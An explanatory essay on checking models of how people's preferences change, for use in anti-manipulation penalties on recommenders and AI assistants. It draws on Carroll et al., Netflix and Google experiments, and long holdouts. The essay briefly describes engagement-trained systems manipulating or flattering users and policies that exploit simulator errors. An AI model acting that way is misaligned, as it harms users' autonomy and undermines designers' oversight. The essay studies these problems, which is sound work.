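# How to check a model of human preference change when the counterfactual preferences cannot be observed

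## What has to be checked and why it cannot be observed

Recommender systems and AI assistants influence what their users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system trained to maximise long-run engagement has an incentive to manipulate, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others and the system can get more engagement by moving people towards the easy ones. The paper adds that nobody had yet measured how far this happens in practice. An anti-manipulation objective is a training objective meant to remove or penalise that gain. Several proposed objectives penalise the system for moving people's preferences away from where they would have gone without it. To apply the penalty, a designer needs a model of how preferences change on their own, and it is not obvious that anyone can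 check such a model.

Suppose a woman starts using an AI assistant in January to draft work emails. By June she talks to it about her quarrels with her sister, and she would rather confide in it than in her friends. She moved to a new city in March, so she might have lost touch with her friends and warmed to the idea of talking to a machine even without this assistant. Or training might have made the assistant flatter users because flattery keeps them talking, and the flattery might have changed her preference. The designer has six months of chat logs, but the woman used the assistant in every week of them, so the designer has no record of what she would have preferred in June without it.

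Shifts like hers happen. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people held daily conversations with a chatbot. Their preferences for emotional support moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is decent evidence that the kind of conversation matters, but it doesn't answer the designer's question, because the trial had no group that went without ChatGPT. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, notes that without such a group, the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from other influences such as seasonal changes in mood.

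### Preferences, policies and baselines

In the models at issue, a preference is a hidden score. Carroll and colleagues give each user a list of numbers $u_t$ at time $t$, and the value to that user of an item $x$ is the product $u_t^\top x$. Nobody sees these numbers. What a designer sees is choices, and a choice model is the assumed rule that links the two. A common one is the conditional logit, in which the chance of picking an option grows with the exponential of its score. For a choice between confiding in the assistant (score $a$) and in a friend (score $f$), it gives

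$$P(\text{assistant}) = \frac{e^{\beta a}}{e^{\beta a} + e^{\beta f}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person follows her scores. With $\beta = 1$, scores of 3 and 2 send her to the assistant 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it takes scores of 4 and 2 to produce the same 73%. So one record of behaviour fits a mild preference or one twice as strong, depending on what the designer assumes about consistency.

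These scores also capture only a narrow kind of preference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that theirs describe momentary behaviour and are poorly suited to long-term preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) splits preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The woman's score for confiding in the assistant tonight could rise while her wish to be someone with close friends stays the same.

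A policy is the rule a recommender or assistant uses to decide what to show or say, given the history so far. A preference-dynamics model takes a person's history and a policy and predicts how her preferences will change. If she never encountered that policy, the model is predicting her counterfactual preferences, the ones she would have had under it. Natural preference change is the special case in which the policy represents the absence of the AI system's influence.

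"Absence" needs a definition. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes an inaction policy that always does nothing, and counts a system as influencing someone if it makes her preferences more or less likely to follow a given path than they would be under inaction. The 2022 paper used a recommender that picks items at random as a rough substitute for a person who could see all the content and choose freely. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lists three options: simulate a trusted default policy, write down a rule for how preferences usually drift, or freeze preferences at a fixed value, such as their initial one. In that paper's simulation, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even a completely random recommender shifted their preferences somewhat.

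Random baselines make even less sense for an assistant, because one that replies at random is a broken assistant rather than no assistant. For the woman in the example, the baseline might be no assistant, an assistant that declines personal conversation, or last year's version. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open and suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Whether the change would have happened anyway can depend on the baseline, and the designer cannot learn from data which baseline to care about.

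### What a wrong baseline does to the penalty

Once the designer has picked a baseline, the general penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\, D\big(\theta^{\pi}, \hat\theta^{\,0}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward from policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty with weight $\lambda$ on the distance $D$ between the preferences $\theta^{\pi}$ that the policy produces and the preferences $\hat\theta^{\,0}$ that the model predicts under the baseline.

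Published versions differ in form, but in all of these the baseline is a prediction. Kanwal and Tran cap the distance, both in total and at each step, instead of penalizing it. In the 2022 recommender paper, the "distance" is a gap in engagement: how much better the chosen items score under the preferences the system produced than under the baseline ones. (The gap can be negative, so it is not a distance in the usual sense.) The paper subtracts $\lambda$ times this gap from engagement, so it can write its objective as a weighted sum of engagement as the influenced user rates it, with weight $1-\lambda$, and engagement as the uninfluenced user would have rated it, with weight $\lambda$.

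Suppose we score the woman's preference for confiding in an AI over a friend from 0 to 10, take $D$ to be the plain difference, and set $\lambda = 1$. A warm policy earns a reward of 10 and leaves her score at 6 in June, while a reserved policy earns 8 and leaves it at 3.

| Predicted baseline | Warm policy | Reserved policy | Training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 8 − 3 = 5 | Warm |
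| 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8 − 0 = 8 | Reserved |

If she would have reached 6 on her own and the model predicts 3, training selects the reserved policy. The penalty then punishes a harmless change and, worse, rewards a system for holding her three points below where she was heading. If she would have stayed at 3 and the model predicts 6, training selects the warm policy, which moved her three points without being penalized. The rewards and the June scores are the same in both cases, and only the unobserved baseline differs.

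Raising $\lambda$ does not help. At $\lambda = 1$ the warm policy scores higher whenever the predicted baseline is above 3.5, and at $\lambda = 10$ whenever it is above 4.4. With the heavier penalty, the result depends almost entirely on the prediction, so an error of a point and a half is enough for the warm policy to be chosen despite its manipulation.

A correct baseline would not make natural change good. Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that tying objectives to natural change means giving up on helping people do better than they would have done alone, and Kanwal and Tran call a no-intervention baseline insufficient where someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. These are objections to the goal, and someone who accepts the goal still has to find out whether the 6 or the 3 is right.

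### One person, two histories

The standard way to write this problem down in statistics is called potential outcomes. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) builds on work by Donald Rubin and defines two possible responses for each person, one under a treatment and one under a control. The effect on person $u$ is the difference, $Y_{\text{with}}(u) - Y_{\text{without}}(u)$. Nobody can observe both terms, because each person lives through only one of the two conditions. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so the effect again depends on the choice of baseline.

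The table gives invented June scores for four users, including scores that could not be observed in practice. The last column shows what a trial would record if coin flips had assigned the assistant to Ana and Dev but not to Ben and Chloe.

| User | With assistant | Without | Effect | Trial records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | +4 | 8 with, ? without |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 0 | ? with, 6 without |
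| Chloe | 3 | 5 | −2 | ? with, 5 without |
| Dev | 7 | 5 | +2 | 7 with, ? without |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | +1 | 7.5 − 5.5 = +2 |

The trial's estimate of +2 misses the true mean of +1 because the trial has only four people. There are six ways to give the assistant to two of the four. Three yield +2 and three yield 0, so they average exactly +1. Randomisation recovers the average effect, the difference in mean outcome between the groups, in the sense that the estimate is right on average over the possible draws. With thousands of users, any single draw will probably land close.

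If the numbers in each column stay the same but are paired differently, 8 with 6, 7 with 5, 6 with 5 and 3 with 4, the means do not change, and neither does anything a randomised trial of any size could detect. But the largest individual effect falls from Ana's 4 to 2. The columns therefore limit what the rows can be but do not determine them. Holland points out that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully it is estimated. A designer can compare average effects in subgroups, such as people who live alone and people who do not. If the averages differ, the effect is not the same for everyone. If they match, a constant effect becomes plausible but is not proven.

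Another way round the Fundamental Problem is to observe the same thing first under one condition and then under the other, as people do when they flick on a light switch. Holland says this assumes that the response does not depend on when it is measured and that the first condition has no lasting effect. Preference change violates both assumptions more or less by definition. If people's wants drift naturally, a score from January cannot stand in for one from June. And if the assistant has had a lasting effect on a user, taking it away for a month does not restore the preferences she had when she signed up in January.

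The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* notes that at least half of the information needed to work out individual effects is always missing. The problem is worse for preferences, because even the rest cannot be observed directly and consists of scores inferred from behaviour or from answers to questions.

### Four claims of rising difficulty

A designer who calls a preference-dynamics model "validated" could mean any of four things.

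1. The model predicts choices under the current policy. Held-out data, which are records kept out of the model's training, are enough to check this.

2. It predicts group averages under the current policy, for instance the mean score of this year's users next June. The designer can wait and measure. Success on the first claim does not guarantee success here, because slow drift barely shows in short-range predictions: 0.01 points a day is invisible in tomorrow's choices and comes to 3 points in 300 days.

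3. It predicts group averages under a new policy. The baseline is usually a policy of this sort, since everyone in the logs has had the system. A direct check needs people, chosen at random, who actually live under the new policy. (The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues checked such a prediction in simulation, with artificial users whose true preferences they could read off.)

4. It predicts one person's counterfactual path, as in the designer's question about the woman in June. No experiment checks this directly. Carroll and colleagues sketch an estimator that infers a user's starting preferences from her later behaviour and then simulates her under another policy, but its training data contain only the path she really took.

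The widest gap is between the second claim and the third. Two models could be fitted to the same logs, in which scores climb from 3 to 6 over six months. One attributes the rise of half a point a month to ordinary life, the other to the assistant. Every user in the logs had the assistant, so the two models predict the same choices and the same averages, and both pass or both fail the first two checks. Without the assistant, the first model predicts a score of 6 and the second predicts 3, which are the two baselines in the penalty table above.

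The claim a penalty requires depends on how it measures distance. Kanwal and Tran compare expected preferences under two policies, and a designer who estimates those expectations from groups of users needs only the third claim. However, movements in opposite directions cancel in this comparison. In the four-person table, the means differ by 1 although users moved by 2 on average. The engagement gap in the 2022 paper rates the items a person chose under one policy by the preferences the same person would have had under another. This requires a claim of the fourth kind unless one assumes that the two histories share nothing beyond their starting point.

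People disagree about what would count as an adequate check, and most positions fall under five views. The first is that accurately predicting what people do is a sufficient test of the model. The second is that only a long randomised holdout can test it, in which the company withholds the system from randomly chosen users for months or years and compares them with users who have it. The third is that this wait is impractical and the company should instead rely on surrogates, which are short-run measures used to predict the long-run effect. The fourth is that the designer should repeatedly ask people what they want and compare the model's predictions with their answers. The fifth is that none of these checks is reliable enough, so safeguards against manipulation should work without a validated model of preference change.

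## The view that accurate prediction of behaviour is test enough

A model of preferences can only be checked against something observable, and platforms observe a great deal of behaviour. Carroll and colleagues (2022) grant that human preferences have no ground truth, but argue that if a model predicts behaviour well, designers can have some confidence in using it to evaluate and penalise preference shifts.

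This view has practical advantages. A platform already has the logs and can run the check before deploying a new policy, so users don't have to spend a year with a manipulative system before anyone finds out that it is manipulative. The method also makes fewer assumptions than earlier ones. As far as the authors know, all previous work on preference shifts in recommenders specified the whole process of preference change by hand, whereas their method learns that process from data and takes only the choice model as given. The view assumes that a model with the wrong preferences will eventually predict a wrong choice if the data are varied enough.

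### From histories to simulated futures

The method starts with a history for each user. At every step the recommender showed a list of items, called a slate, and the user picked one. A neural network takes the history so far and outputs a belief about the user's preferences at the next step, meaning a probability for each set of preferences she might have. The assumed choice model then turns the belief into a predicted choice:

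$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}),$$

where $s$ stands for slates, $x$ for choices and $u$ for preferences. Suppose the network gives a 60% probability that a viewer is a sports fan, who would pick the sports clip from the next slate 90% of the time, and a 40% probability that she is someone who would pick it 20% of the time. The predicted chance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If she does pick the clip, training adjusts the network so that histories like hers produce a stronger belief in the fan. After thousands of histories the network has an implicit model of how preferences move, although nobody ever gave it a preference to learn from.

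To predict the effect of a policy that nobody has deployed, the designer runs the model forward. The new policy supplies a slate, the model draws a choice the user might make, and the designer adds both to her history as if they had happened. The designer repeats this up to the date of interest and averages over many simulated futures. To estimate natural change, Carroll and colleagues use the random recommender as the new policy. Simulated histories can be unlike anything in the training data, and Carroll and colleagues say only that one can be hopeful if the real data come from many different policies.

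### What the 2022 simulation tested

All the results in the paper come from simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and users prefer items whose directions are closer to their own. Everyone starts near 130 degrees and drifts towards preferences that look easier to satisfy, given what the feed has been showing. By design, users at 80 and 270 degrees choose more consistently, especially those at 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Under random recommendations, most users drift towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise long-run engagement drives them to 270.

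The data were 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 held out. On the held-out histories, the network predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation using the true dynamics. It also reproduced the average drift under random recommendations, although none of the histories came from that policy.

But the network had seen something close to the random recommender's policy in training. In half the histories, the recommender showed the full mix of content 80% of the time, while the random recommender always does. A company whose users have all had the same personalised assistant has no data like that. The network did somewhat worse on a harder task, predicting what particular users would have preferred had they met random recommendations from the start.

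The most useful finding for validation is that the method predicted held-out choices less accurately when its choice model made a wrong assumption about how consistently users follow their preferences. The error fell when the assumption was less wrong. A designer can also measure this error with real users, and so could use it to compare candidate choice models.

Testing a model's predictions of behaviour can only expose mistakes that change the predicted choices. The paper acknowledges that several beliefs about preferences can produce exactly the same choices, but reports that this caused no trouble in its experiments. One reason may be that the simulated users differed in what they liked but not in how much they liked it, so the method could not confuse a mild preference with a strong one, as it could with real people.

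The paper then scores each policy by how much users would value the items they chose under the preferences they have developed by then, under their initial preferences and under their natural ones, and adds the three scores. With everything computed from the true dynamics, the scores came out as intended. Unpenalised RL got more engagement than a myopic recommender that looks only one step ahead (7.49 against 5.71), but scored lower under users' natural preferences (−1.09 against 2.01). Adding the penalty cut RL's engagement to 5.28 and raised its total score from 6.33 to 16.05. These results support the penalty only for a designer who already has a perfect model.

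The next comparison replaces the true dynamics with the learned model. In the table, "Simulator" refers to a policy trained on the learned model's simulated users.

| RL policy | Engagement: true / model | Under natural preferences: true / model | Total: true / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
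| Unpenalised, trained in simulator | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained in simulator | 5.48 / 5.78 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

For the policy in the top row, the model got the sign of the natural score wrong. It estimated that these users would have mildly liked the items they ended up choosing if their preferences had developed naturally, when on balance they would have disliked them. The penalty measures the gap between engagement and the natural score, which was 8.58, but the model estimated it at 3.53. A model that had done nearly as well as possible on held-out histories therefore missed almost 60% of the manipulation in the most manipulative policy trained on true users.

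The model still ranked the penalised policies far above the unpenalised ones, which the authors take as initial evidence that the approach can work without observing preferences. That seems fair, but the test is coarse because the true totals of the two groups differ by about ten points. The true totals of the two penalised policies differ by only half a point, and the model ranked these in the wrong order, favouring the one trained in its own simulator. One would expect an error in that direction if training in a simulator rewards policies for exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

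Ranking is also not all that a penalty needs. With the true numbers, the penalised policy in the table beats the unpenalised one (both trained on true users) once $\lambda$, the weight on the natural score in the penalised objective, exceeds 0.28. If the designer measures engagement correctly but takes the natural scores from the model, the threshold rises to 0.55, and at $\lambda = 0.4$ the manipulative policy wins. (If the engagement figures come from the model as well, the errors happen to offset each other and the right policy wins.)

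Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their results would hold for real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world and might take far more, and more varied, data to model.

### Borrowing constraints from psychology

If several models predict the logged choices equally well, a designer might rule some out because people's preferences do not change in the way those models describe. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, propose that the designer start from an effect that psychologists have documented, write it as an equation, simulate it with different recommenders and look for implausible results. The designer would compare the model's predictions with data from a deployed system only after these steps. They criticise the simulated users in the paper by Carroll and colleagues on these grounds.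 The rule that people drift towards convenient preferences comes from an economic theory, and Carroll and colleagues do not discuss whether it describes people who use recommenders.

Two of their examples show how far this gets a designer. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. In one experiment they cite, each additional exposure to a product's shape raised people's rating of it by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to return to a personal baseline whatever happens. As equations for a preference $\pi_t$, with $v_t$ the content shown, $b$ the baseline and $\gamma$ the speed of change, they are

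$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(v_t - \pi_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(b - \pi_t).$$

Suppose a user's preference rises from 3 towards 6 while the system shows her only content at 6. Mere exposure would explain the rise, and so would adaptation towards a baseline of 6. The equations for the two effects are then identical, so we can't distinguish them using any record from that system. If the system switched to content at 0, her preference would fall towards 0 under mere exposure but keep moving towards 6 under adaptation. Both effects have experimental support, so we can't determine from psychology which one is changing her preference.

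The plausibility check does rule out some models. Curmei and colleagues point to a published model in which repeated recommendation makes a person's interest in a topic grow without limit, which is implausible. The check also raises doubts about one of their own models, in which people come to like content more if it is better than they expected and less if it is worse. In simulation, their interest swings up and down, a pattern Curmei and colleagues have not seen in the psychological literature. They leave open whether the model is bad or recommenders are a kind of stimulus psychologists have not studied. They did not carry out the comparison with real data, and they do not claim that their models would fit it.

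### A randomised check at Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Netflix and two universities first posted in November 2025, reports a much tougher test of a choice model, on real people. The model gives each title a score that depends on how well it matches the viewer's current preferences, which the model computes from her viewing history. The score gets a bonus if Netflix recommends the title in a prominent place. A conditional logit turns these scores into the probability that she watches each of about 7,000 titles, or nothing, on a given day.

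To test it, Zielnicki and colleagues changed what people saw. They randomly assigned users to eight arms of about a million each for five weeks. Each arm favoured one category, such as films over series, and showed less of a random set of titles outside it. When a title becomes less visible, some of the views it loses go to other titles and some disappear. The diversion ratio measures where they go. From the set $g$ of less visible titles to a title $k$, it is

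$$D_{g\to k} = \frac{P_k(g) - P_k(\emptyset)}{-\sum_{j\in g}\big(P_j(g) - P_j(\emptyset)\big)},$$

where $P(g)$ is the probability that people choose a title in that arm and $P(\emptyset)$ the probability in the control arm. If the less visible titles lose 100 views and one other show gains 30, the ratio for that show is 0.3. The researchers fitted the model to the control arm alone, simulated the change made in each of the other arms and compared the predicted ratios with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.86, and $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions accounted for, was 0.73.

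This is much stronger evidence than success on held-out data, because the model had to predict behaviour under recommendations it had not been fitted to, and random assignment rules out the possibility that the arms contained different kinds of people. The study also gives some idea of how much the ordinary test can miss, because a model can predict what people watch considerably better than what they would watch instead. A variant that relied on descriptions of titles reproduced the titles' overall shares of viewing with an $R^2$ of 0.96, but its $R^2$ on the diversion ratios was only 0.65. Some of the drop is probably noise, since the ratios come from small differences between arms.

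The experiment validates a model of choice. People in different arms saw different homepages throughout, so someone who watched more films because her homepage showed more of them may have had the same tastes as before. The model does let preferences change with viewing history, but the paper's stated interest is more in how preferences evolve than in whether people keep watching similar things because past viewing changed their taste or because they had that taste all along. An anti-manipulation penalty depends on that distinction. Netflix could test for changes in taste with the same design by giving every arm the same homepage after the five weeks and checking whether the model predicted any differences that remained. Advocates of long holdouts would add that five weeks is too short for slow changes to show.

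The changes in visibility were also no larger than those in Netflix's routine experiments. The model predicts that engagement would fall by 16% under entirely random recommendations, the baseline in the 2022 simulation, but no group in the experiment received them. According to the paper, viewers would probably trust such recommendations less, an effect the model leaves out.

### Users who choose with the algorithm in mind

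All of these models assume that a choice reflects what the person wants from the item in front of her. People also choose in order to influence what the algorithm shows them next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built and analysed the behaviour of 657. Every participant heard songs drawn at random from the same pool in two five-minute sessions, and only the instructions differed. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Because the songs were randomly chosen, taste cannot explain the difference.

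Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who heard about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who heard nothing about the algorithm, although their instructions never mentioned likes. In a separate comparison, participants who expected personalised recommendations at the end clicked more on the player's other controls, which nobody had told them mattered. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they change their behaviour on real platforms to influence their recommendations, and some said they ignore content they enjoy so that they won't get too much of it.

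Suppose the woman with the assistant learns that her chats shape its later replies. She doesn't want it to keep raising her quarrels with her sister, so she takes 50% of them to the assistant instead of 73%. With $\beta = 1$ in the choice model, the difference between her scores for the assistant and for a friend drops from 1 to 0. The model then shows that she no longer prefers the assistant, although she is only holding back. If she keeps holding back, the model will correctly predict 50% every month and pass the test. The error would appear only under a baseline without personalisation, where she has no reason to hold back, but that is the baseline for which the designer needs the prediction.

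Defenders of prediction can rely on behaviour that takes more effort than a click, such as the time a user spends. This helps somewhat, since what participants were told about the algorithm did not significantly change how long they listened on average. But those who expected recommendations spent nearly a fifth less time on each song, apparently to get through more songs and give more feedback.

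Designers could also include the user's strategy in the choice model. Cen and colleagues describe a user who maximises her enjoyment over many steps, given her beliefs about the algorithm. A designer would have to know those beliefs to use this model, and the researchers did not try to fit it to their data.

The best reply to the problem of strategic behaviour is probably to test predictions under a randomised change of policy, as Netflix did. Behaviour that depends on the policy should then cause prediction errors, but only if users notice the change and adjust to it. It is also unclear how large the problem is outside the laboratory, since a ten-minute session with a music player is good evidence about how people use feedback buttons but weaker evidence about which films they choose to watch.

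### How milk came to look addictive

Economists have already had a model of preference change that passed its own test and was wrong. In the theory of rational addiction, which Becker and Murphy set out in 1988, the more of a good someone has consumed, the more she enjoys the next unit, and she takes this into account when deciding how much to consume now. The standard test fits an equation to consumption over time:

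$$c_t = a_0 + a_1 c_{t-1} + a_2\, p_t + a_3 c_{t+1},$$

where $c$ is consumption and $p$ is price. A positive $a_1$ counts as evidence that past consumption feeds the appetite, and a positive $a_3$ as evidence that people look ahead.

*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the test to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three came out as addictive. In the Canadian data, milk looked more addictive than cigarettes.

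It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose milk consumption merely drifts, so that each month's figure is $\rho$ times the last one plus noise. The best linear guess at one month from the months on either side of it is then

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,\big(c_{t-1} + c_{t+1}\big).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, both coefficients are about 0.5. Both will therefore tend to be positive for any slow-moving series, whether or not anyone's appetite has changed. Auld and Grootendorst confirmed this in simulations of highly persistent series and found other causes of the same false result, such as prices that respond even slightly to demand. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from persistence using time-series data.

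Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic and that the problem lies in the equation. The theory's solution must satisfy that equation, but so do infinitely many runaway paths. They replace it with an equation that uses future prices instead of future consumption, so foresight must appear as a response today to a price change that people expect later. With the new equation and the same Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges no longer look addictive, but cigarettes still do.

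So a better test can sometimes rescue a model of this kind. But that took well over a decade, and economists knew there was a problem only because everyone knows milk is not addictive. Someone modelling how people come to confide in an assistant has no such obvious case to check against. She could construct one by running the model on a preference that the assistant cannot plausibly have affected, such as a preference for tea over coffee among people who only ask it about spreadsheets. If the model implies that the assistant changed that preference, something is wrong with the model.

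The 2022 method is less exposed to this mistake than the milk studies were, because it uses individual histories in which the slates vary, whereas Auld and Grootendorst used national totals. How much less exposed it is depends on what varies in the logs. The repaired test can distinguish cigarettes from milk because prices changed and people responded. If every user had the same assistant throughout, the logs contain no change that could serve the same purpose as those price changes.

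## The view that only long randomised holdouts can test the model

A company whose users have all had the same assistant can create the missing variation by withholding the assistant, or a change to it, from a randomly chosen holdout group (unrelated to held-out data). On this view, a preference-dynamics model has not really been tested until a company has kept such a group for months or years and compared the group's preferences with the model's predictions.

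*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for this view, though it is about long-run outcomes in general. It reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its standard example is a platform that changes its ranking algorithm, watches clicks and visits for a week and wants to know how many people will use the product each day in six months. Platforms usually extrapolate, because a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The participants did not object to extrapolating, but they agreed that nobody can validate a method for it without running at least some long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues write that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment" for this purpose.

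Part of their evidence comes from a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many ads people heard. Random assignment gave researchers a trustworthy estimate of the long-term effects, which they compared with estimates from methods that don't rely on random assignment. Those methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that people who use a service heavily this month also use it heavily next year, partly because they have more free time.

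This argument needs some additions to apply to preferences. The workshop dealt with outcomes such as daily use and revenue, and companies record little else in most holdouts. If the baseline is no assistant, usage can't be compared between the groups, because nobody in the holdout group uses the assistant. The company has to record something that both groups can supply, such as whom they would rather confide in. Sigerson and colleagues also set aside the combined effect of many changes, which is closer to what a designer wants to know when the baseline is life without the system. Their reasons for preferring experiments still apply in that case, but their practical experience applies only partly.

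### What to withhold

The right design depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an assistant that declines personal conversation, the company can run a single-feature holdout, in which the two groups' products differ in one feature. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have run single-feature experiments for three months or more. Facebook ran one on notifications for over a year, and Airbnb's experiments on pricing algorithms typically take four months. The result is easy to interpret, but it covers only the feature tested.

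If the baseline is last year's version, the company needs a cumulative holdback, which keeps one group on an old version while everyone else gets each update. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that Netflix ran with 8,559,252 subscribers from February to April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the starting version of the recommender and the other got every update. The updates were routine, such as changes to the model's architecture and to the weight it gave to plays and thumbs ratings. Compared with the frozen version, they raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%, and moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

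It is unclear whether the updates changed anyone's taste, because the groups saw different recommendations throughout, as in Netflix's five-week experiment. Aridor and colleagues assume that taste stayed fixed and that a better algorithm more often finds what a user would enjoy. That is plausible over 60 days, but the ratings don't show whether it is true. People with the updated version gave 0.57% more positive thumbs in total, but they gave them to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that these people were also watching marginal titles they would otherwise have skipped.

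The treatment in a cumulative holdback also keeps changing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the result reflects a sequence of updates, and that some algorithms change even when nobody is working on them because they keep learning from new data. To test a model this way, a designer has to record which version of the algorithm ran each day and have the model predict the effect of that sequence.

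For a baseline of no assistant, the company has to withhold the whole product, ideally from people who have not yet started using it.

### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) add a final period in which both groups get the same treatment, to find out whether the people themselves have changed. They worked on search ads at Google and wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads, which they call ads blindness. Suppose one group has seen more ads than the other for three months, and both now see the same ads. Any difference in how often the groups click must then be due to chance or to how the earlier months changed them.

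The drawback is that the company learns nothing until the treatment ends. To follow the change as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added another group. Each day, Google selects a new set of people who normally see the old ads and shows them the new ones. Both groups then see the same ads, but only the original group has had time to get used to them.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, who work at Microsoft, write this kind of comparison out as algebra. In their model, the average outcome at time $t$ is

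$$\mu_t = \alpha + \beta_t + (\tau + \delta)\,I,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta_t$ is whatever the date does to everyone, $\tau$ is the immediate effect of the treatment and $\delta$ is what users have learned from exposure to it. $I$ is 1 for people who have the treatment and 0 for the rest. Suppose one group has had the assistant since January and another gets it in July, when its $\delta$ is still zero. The difference between them in July is

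$$(\alpha + \beta_t + \tau + \delta) - (\alpha + \beta_t + \tau) = \delta.$$

If the January group takes 60% of its personal problems to the assistant that month and the July group takes 45%, the earlier exposure raised that share by 15 percentage points.

Those 15 points are a lasting change in behaviour, but calling them a change in preference requires further argument. The January group may just have learned how to get good answers. Similarly, people who have stopped clicking on ads may like useful ads as much as ever but have learned not to expect any. The gap can also close during measurement as the July group gets used to the assistant, so the measurement should start early.

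When Google used the method on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. The direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen, which *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. On phones the effects were so strong that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. All these measurements are averages over groups of users, so they cannot check a prediction for one person.

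Another search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to the side of the page for two months. Users who saw fewer prominent ads gradually searched less, and the drop persisted, according to Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*. This result is less intuitive, and someone modelling how people react to ads would probably not have predicted it, which is a point in favour of running the experiment.

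Sadeghi and colleagues think the extra groups are usually not worthwhile, because they require many users and significant changes to a company's experimentation system. They prefer to run an ordinary two-group test and track how the gap between the groups changes over time. This has more statistical power, but it means counting every change in the gap as learning, even if the treatment just works differently in December. They think large effects of that sort are rare, but Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to adjust for them through modelling. An assistant's immediate effect will probably keep changing if it gets a new underlying model every few months, so the common period seems worthwhile for assistants.

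### Nine years of Facebook without ads

The closest example of a long holdout combined with a measure of preference comes from Facebook. Since 2013 the company has shown no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5% of its users. It assigns each user to a group at sign-up, using a number computed from their user ID, and they stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook. Users don't know which group they are in, and Facebook keeps the ad-free group to check that its systems are running as expected (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024, working-paper version of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*).

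In spring 2022 the researchers asked whether people with ads valued Facebook less. The later version of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 53,083 people in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the ad-free group. The researchers offered each person one randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month, which the person could accept or refuse. They told respondents that a random sample of those who accepted would really receive the offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. They emailed offers to 381 people, and 113 completed the month and got paid.

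The median person wanted $31.95 in the ad-free group and $31.04 in the group with ads. This difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.43$). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from −$3.06 to +$1.25. (The paper labels this interval as ad-free minus ads, but its medians imply the reverse.) So the data are compatible with ads having no effect and with ads taking away nearly a tenth of Facebook's value to the median user.

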